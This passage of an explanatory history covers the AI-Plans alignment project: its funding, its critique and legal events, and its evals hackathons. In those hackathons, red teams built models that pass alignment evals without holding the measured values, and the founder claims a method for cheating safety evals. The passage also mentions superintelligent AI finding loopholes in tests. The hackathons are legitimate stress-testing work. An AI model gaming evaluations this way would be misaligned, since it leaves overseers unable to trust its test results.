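The request raised $5,370, a little over a quarter of its target, in two gifts. Since Baird gave $370, the other $5,000 almost certainly came from Greg Colbourn, the only other person who commented in support as a donor.

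Colbourn thought the site was useful for illustrating that there were "basically no viable AI Alignment plans" for avoiding disaster if advanced AI arrived soon, which he saw as a reason to pause AI development. He was also impressed by the team's progress over the previous few months. His purpose was consistent with the founding post, which had said that the site could help people push for regulation of the worst plans, but he was funding it to support a more pessimistic conclusion than Kumar's. Kumar wanted to speed up alignment research by showing researchers which problems to fix.

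The site was weak evidence for Colbourn's conclusion that no viable plan existed, though that conclusion may still be right. Every serious plan has vulnerabilities, so a list of them does not show that none of the plans could work. To show that, critics would have to find a fatal flaw in each one. The site had too few critiques per plan to do this, and Soares's main complaint was that the December critics had hardly looked for fatal flaws.

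Baird's simpler reason was that he liked having a clear list of possible plans and their vulnerabilities. Kumar had set out to build this compendium in Stage 1, and it is valuable whether or not the ranking works.

Austin Chen approved the request for Manifund and agreed with Colbourn that AI-Plans had made good progress, including on its design. His response was warmer than his comment on *Ranked contributable compendium of alignment plans*, though he did not say that the site had found the users he had expected it to lack. He also liked some of the December judges, "such as Nate Soares and Tetraspace". Kumar thanked him and pointed out that Tetraspace had been a participant. Soares had been a judge, but the marks he gave make it hard to read his involvement as an endorsement.

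### The money as a whole

The private gift that paid for the December prizes was separate from Colbourn's $5,000, though it was worth about the same. Kumar listed the private gift in the January request as money the group had already received. About $2,000 of it went toward prizes, which matches the $1,000 he had offered in September plus the $1,000 he offered across the two stages in December. The rest went to developing the site.

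| Money received | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Strategy, recorded on Manifund in 2023 | $500 | August prizes |
| Private donor, by January 2024 | about $5,000 | September and December prizes, site development |
| Almost certainly Colbourn, on Manifund | $5,000 | team pay and prizes |
| Baird, on Manifund | $370 | team pay and prizes |

That totals about $10,900, of which $5,870 appears in Kumar's Manifund account. The $5,370 from January would have covered either the prizes for five more contests the size of December's or about $1,340 for each of the four co-founders.

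Kumar withdrew all three Manifund donations, but the withdrawals do not show how he spent the money. Chen had said in 2023 that he was curious to see a retrospective on the first contest. Kumar does not appear to have published a closing report on the January grant either, so donors could not see how much of their money went to prizes and how much to the team.

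## From critiques to hackathons, a research program and legal events, 2024 to 2026

When Kumar sought the January 2024 grant, he promised donors a rebuilt site and more critique-a-thons. Over the next two years he put most of his effort into other events.

### The site after the grant

AI-Plans had told donors that it held critique-a-thons "bi-monthly", presumably meaning every two months, but the December 2023 contest appears to have been the last. In January 2024 Kumar created *AI-Plans (website)*, an Alignment Forum page that collects posts about the project. Ten months later it still listed only the four posts he had added at the start. This is weak evidence that the contests had stopped, because he also held a legal event in 2024 and did not list it. A comment he wrote after a research program in 2025 is better evidence. In the comments on *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*,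 he said he was "thinking of doing more critique-a-thons and reviving the peer review platform", which suggests that people had stopped using the platform.

When Kumar recommended the site in a LessWrong discussion of for-profit safety projects, another user could not find out how it worked, who had created or moderated it, or how it ranked plans, and suggested adding the answers to the site. Kumar replied that some new writers would update the "About Us" section. In the meantime he offered an out-of-date newsletter, an internal team document and a preview of the rebuilt site, which he warned had a largely broken layout. In a later appeal for a designer, he admitted that the group was communicating its work "absolutely terribly".

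Someone else who checked the site, apparently in 2025, reported on the EA Forum that only one plan scored above zero. The commenter took this as a sign that people in AI safety are good at criticizing plans and bad at replacing them. But the low scores could equally mean that hardly anyone was voting.

Kumar does not seem to have published totals for plans or critiques after January 2024. In 2025 he said that he had read more than 120 alignment plans himself, and that the vast majority did not even try to solve the hard part of the problem. That opinion helps explain why he moved from collecting plans to looking for new ones.

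### Two legal events in 2024

Kumar's first event of 2024 was a one-day "Law-a-Thon", with sign-ups due by February 1. Participants would spend the morning looking for technical advances that made new policies possible. His example was machine unlearning, making a trained model forget particular data, which might strengthen people's right to have a company erase information about them. Pairs would then argue for and against one proposal, swapping sides as in the critique-a-thons. They could finish by drafting a policy of up to five pages or explaining why there should be no such policy.

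A commenter called this "the wrong path", arguing that companies were already breaking the law if they copied copyrighted work into commercial datasets without permission, or collected personal data without letting people see and erase it. The commenter thought an event that ignored this would help AI companies keep growing. The copyright claim was less settled than the commenter suggested, since countries allow different exceptions. The privacy point is stronger because European law already gives people a right to erasure. Unlearning might help a company obey that law, but it does not by itself create a need for a new one.

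A two-week "ideathon" on legal liability followed in December 2024. Teams of lawyers, researchers and developers were to propose ways to decide who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Kumar's suggestions included treating an AI agent as a subcontractor and giving AI systems a legal status like a corporation's. He planned to send the winning proposals to as many lawmaking bodies as possible and said he had one country lined up, but did not name it.

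### The evals hackathons

In *Making progress bars for Alignment*, Kumar argued that AI companies have many benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for measuring how capable their models are, but far fewer alignment evals, which measure whether a model has the values its developers intended. He thought none of the existing alignment evals he listed measured whether good behavior would last as models became more capable. Only one, SALAD-Bench, tested whether good behavior was robust, and it covered only prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. He thought there were so few alignment evals because too few people had tried to make them.

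AI-Plans held a week-long hackathon on the problem from January 25 to February 2, 2025, and another from April 26 to May 3. The organizers supplied ten versions of one model that differed only in how developers had trained them on preferences. If two versions scored differently on a test, the training method was therefore the likely reason.

"Blue teams" built better tests, while "red teams" tried to produce models that scored well on existing tests without having the values those tests were meant to measure. According to AI-Plans' *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* page, participants in the second hackathon needed only basic Python and a general idea of how people train neural networks. Teams of two to five had to submit their code and a two-page summary.

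The prizes totaled $150, with $50 each for the best red team, the best new benchmark and the benchmark that caught the most bad models. Teams could also claim up to $50 for computing costs. The booking site Luma lists 159 attendees, though that may include everyone who registered. Either way, AI-Plans drew far more interest than it had in September 2023, when it offered much larger prizes. Kumar had needed cash prizes to attract critics, but people evidently wanted to learn about evals anyway.

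Kumar later admitted that the first hackathon had been disorganized and said the second went really well. James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers, was surprised by the quality of the work at the second and found some of the evals "incredibly impressive given budgetary + time constraints". Kumar published this with other testimonials in an advertisement for his next program, so he had an incentive to choose the most favorable ones. Most of the others are about what people learned. For example, a data analyst at the nonprofit CareerVillage used the hackathon to help a colleague start testing AI at work. The testimonials are decent evidence that AI-Plans could teach beginners, but weaker evidence that it produced useful research.

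Kumar said a January research team, which included a JPMorgan Chase researcher and a high-school student, had made one of the first evals for language models based on their internal workings. In his appeal for a designer, he credited AI-Plans with several "alignment breakthroughs", including a way to cheat every safety eval run through a company's online interface. That would be an important result, but he did not describe the experiments behind it.

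### The workshop paper

One project from the second hackathon is much easier to assess. Martin Leitgab, a participant, wrote that his team had turned its project into a paper, which had been accepted by a workshop on multi-agent systems at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper is almost certainly *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), since Leitgab is a co-author and it appeared at that workshop.

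The team wanted to know whether tests of a single AI model predict how a group of models will behave. They used six fairly small or cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the Greatest Good Benchmark, a set of 90 moral statements. A model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Some statements are about harming people for a greater good, and others are about caring equally for everyone, even when that requires personal sacrifice.

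The models first answered alone, 12 times per statement. Groups of six then took turns answering in a shared chat for four rounds, and the team averaged the final answers. Some groups contained six copies of one model and others one copy of each. In another setup, a supervisor model exchanged messages with the agents one at a time to try to bring them to agreement. The study collected more than 237,000 responses.

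The team also reworded every statement. In an invented example, a model that disagrees with "It is right to harm one person to save several" should give it a low number. The reworded version would be "It is wrong to harm one person to save several", with the scale reversed so that 1 means strong agreement. A consistent model should give both versions the same number.

Most of the models' scores on harm shifted a lot with the wording, and some crossed the neutral point of 4, so the same model could appear to hold opposite views. Meta's Llama was steady on harm but changed its answers about caring equally for everyone. Erisken and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught most models to react to whichever harm a question mentions first. The benchmark may therefore not be measuring moral preferences at all, which is the sort of weakness Kumar had asked the red teams to find.

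Groups also gave different answers from single models, often more extreme ones, as though the agents had encouraged each other. For most models, the team could not show that solo scores predicted the group's scores. The supervisor did not reliably get the other agents to reason as it did.

The paper's claim about "peer pressure" is weaker. The team chose its instructions so that most groups would settle on one answer within four rounds, which makes the agreement unsurprising. It identified peer pressure by having another AI classify the agents' stated reasons, which may not be the real causes of their answers. Answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of what a group of agents would do with a real task. Still, this is a proper experiment whose result others can check, and AI-Plans deserves some credit for it.

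Even a much better eval would leave a gap in Kumar's strategy. When he posted his overall plan on LessWrong, a commenter preferred it in some ways to the AI companies' own plans, saying the companies did not try hard enough to break their own tests, but pointed out that a superintelligent AI could find loopholes that the best researchers had missed. Kumar agreed and said that the evals were ultimately a way to speed up theoretical work.

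### The Moonshot Alignment Program

Kumar's next project was meant to do some of that work. The Moonshot Alignment Program, which he advertised in *directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, would run from August 2 to September 6, 2025. Small teams would look for ways to make an AI do what people want, with strong evidence that the method would still work on a superintelligence. They could choose from five tracks:

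- **Agent foundations theory:** mathematical models of agents and of how they form values.
- **Applied agent foundations:** building and testing such models.
- **Neuroscience:** AI designs inspired by how the brain encodes values.
- **Preference optimization:** better ways to train values into a model.
- **Open track:** anything original that did not fit the others.

The program was free and part-time, at ten or more hours a week. Its mentors included Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth. Applicants sent a CV and estimated how likely they were to keep up the hours, then took a timed test of 15 multiple-choice questions. Those who qualified would form teams on Discord and submit a proposal. The organizers would consider how well each team improved its proposal after feedback.

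According to AI-Plans' *How is the program structured*, teams on the practical tracks should have a method working by the end of the third week and spend the fourth trying to break it. They would then present posters at an online demo day, where visitors paid €5 or €10 and a company could buy a 15-minute talk for €2,000.

Kumar guaranteed personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and to the first 100 teams that sent in proposals. Applications closed on July 27, six days before the start. At 15 minutes each, feedback on 300 applications would take 75 hours, not counting the proposals.

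When Kumar sought funds for the program, he wrote that he was confident it would get more than 200 sign-ups and have at least 50 talented people working on the problem. It got 298 sign-ups, about half of them from people with PhDs, according to Kumar. Only about 15 people (5%) took part. The program started two weeks late.

### What went wrong

Kumar described the failure in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*. He had expected to delegate the feedback to more technical colleagues, but he found that a reviewer also needed to write well, understand what alignment research requires and have several hours free every day. He was the only person on the team who met all these requirements.

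A teammate had meanwhile written software to rank the applicants with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns many comparisons between two candidates into a score for each. If applicant A has a score of a and applicant B a score of b, the model estimates how likely a reviewer is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

With scores of 3 and 1, for example, A would win 75% of the time. Kumar suspected that this was too complicated but did not want to discourage a volunteer. Fixing the software took several days, and reviewing by hand was faster. The tool also suited his promise poorly, since applicants could not learn from a score what they should improve.

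The research guides for the tracks caused another delay. Even the team's technical members had to read far more and learn far more mathematics than Kumar had expected. He also mentioned poor coordination and mistakes with the booking page and forms.

He promised to announce the next program at least three months ahead, guarantee feedback only to the first 50 applicants and send the rest a prepared explanation. He also promised to begin with a simple reading list and ask experienced researchers for help sooner. He had already brought in a well-organized teammate who might become a co-founder and two more technical people, and had replaced weekly progress meetings with individual calls.

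These remedies are sensible, although he seems to have been slow to learn one of them. His post-mortem advised against experimenting with custom software at the last minute, but in an earlier comment about the program he had said that AI-Plans was building its own event-booking system because Luma was so frustrating.

A commenter suggested a simpler fix, which was to start on time and either drop the feedback for rejected applicants or send it a month later. The commenter was surely right, because the feedback did nothing for the research. The episode shows that Kumar had a problem with priorities as well as time.

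In the post-mortem, Kumar did not say how many of the 298 passed the test, so the 5% does not separate people he turned away from people who gave up. He also did not name a finished project or a research result. He counted what he had learned and the researchers he had met as benefits, and two of the senior people he met were joining his team.

### The London Law-a-Thon

In October 2025 AI-Plans returned to law with a weekend event, in London and online, that paired lawyers with AI safety researchers. The *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* page lists three problems. In one, teams had to decide who should pay when an AI product discriminates against people and three different companies made the underlying model, built the product and sold it. In another, they prepared a countersuit against an AI developer whose contract pushed most of the risk onto its customers.

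The remaining problem was about evidence. Suppose a bank adapts a general-purpose model to assess loans, and the adapted model discriminates. A court might test the original model, find no discrimination and blame the bank. Teams had to explain why the court's test would miss any flaw in the original that appears only when someone adapts it.

Katalina, who organized the event with Kumar, reported that more than 45 lawyers had signed up within two days of the launch. She had expected mostly law students but got senior lawyers from well-known firms. Researchers were harder to find, and she still needed at least 40. She asked LessWrong readers who had liked the announcement why they had not signed up. A commenter on Kumar's notice gave a possible reason, writing that people there worried mainly about human extinction, and that legal liability for extinction makes little sense. But Kumar's case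 did not depend on suing anyone after a catastrophe, because he hoped that customers who understood the risks would refuse to accept so much liability, and that this would cost the AI companies billions of dollars now.

Luma lists 140 people as having attended. Before the event, a commenter with a legal background had raised two concerns. Katalina replied that she had long experience in the industry, that most of the lawyers came through her network and that confirmed participants would get preparatory materials. She had not worked with AI-Plans before, and vouched for Kumar by citing his past hackathons and the judges of the December 2023 critique-a-thon, including Nate Soares. The materials and her own experience were more relevant, since judging critiques of alignment papers has little to do with running a legal exercise.

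### Funders and a new direction

By then Kumar was complaining on LessWrong that people who fund alignment research told applicants not to "bullshit" but wanted their own kind of it, which they would not specify. He preferred venture capitalists, who asked how a project would make money and what proof he had. Elsewhere he accused safety funders of favoring credentials and insiders over merit, and proposed that they make applications anonymous and ask for predictions that could turn out false.

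Another LessWrong user replied that anonymity would hide track records, which are useful information. The same user worried that people who had committed to predictions would find it harder to change course when they had a better idea. Kumar said he had come to favor paying people for work after it had proved useful.

Kumar's complaint about vague funders does not fit his own experience with Austin Chen, though it may well be true of some others. In 2023 Chen had told him plainly that more users might change his mind, but Kumar never said in his requests that year or the next how many users the site had. He also included few of the testable predictions he now wanted from others. His forecast for Moonshot was a useful exception because it showed that he was much better at attracting applicants than at running a program for them.

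Kumar advertised for a co-founder, apparently in 2026. By then AI-Plans was making courses to help companies' lawyers sue AI developers and negotiate better contracts with them. It still did alignment research occasionally, but as "a much lower priority". Kumar offered $200 to anyone who recommended a person he then worked with happily for two weeks. He was willing to drop the courses if the co-founder had a better idea for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

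Kumar expected successful lawsuits to set precedents that would make it harder for AI companies to raise money and pay for training new models. He also expected customers to keep better records of what their AI systems did, which might reveal early signs of danger, and thought governments might become more willing to shut the companies down. Better record-keeping is the most plausible of these effects, since a customer can start it without winning a case. The rest depends on courts ruling against developers often enough to frighten investors. The courses could also help AI companies, because a customer whose lawyers have negotiated a safer contract has less reason to avoid buying AI.
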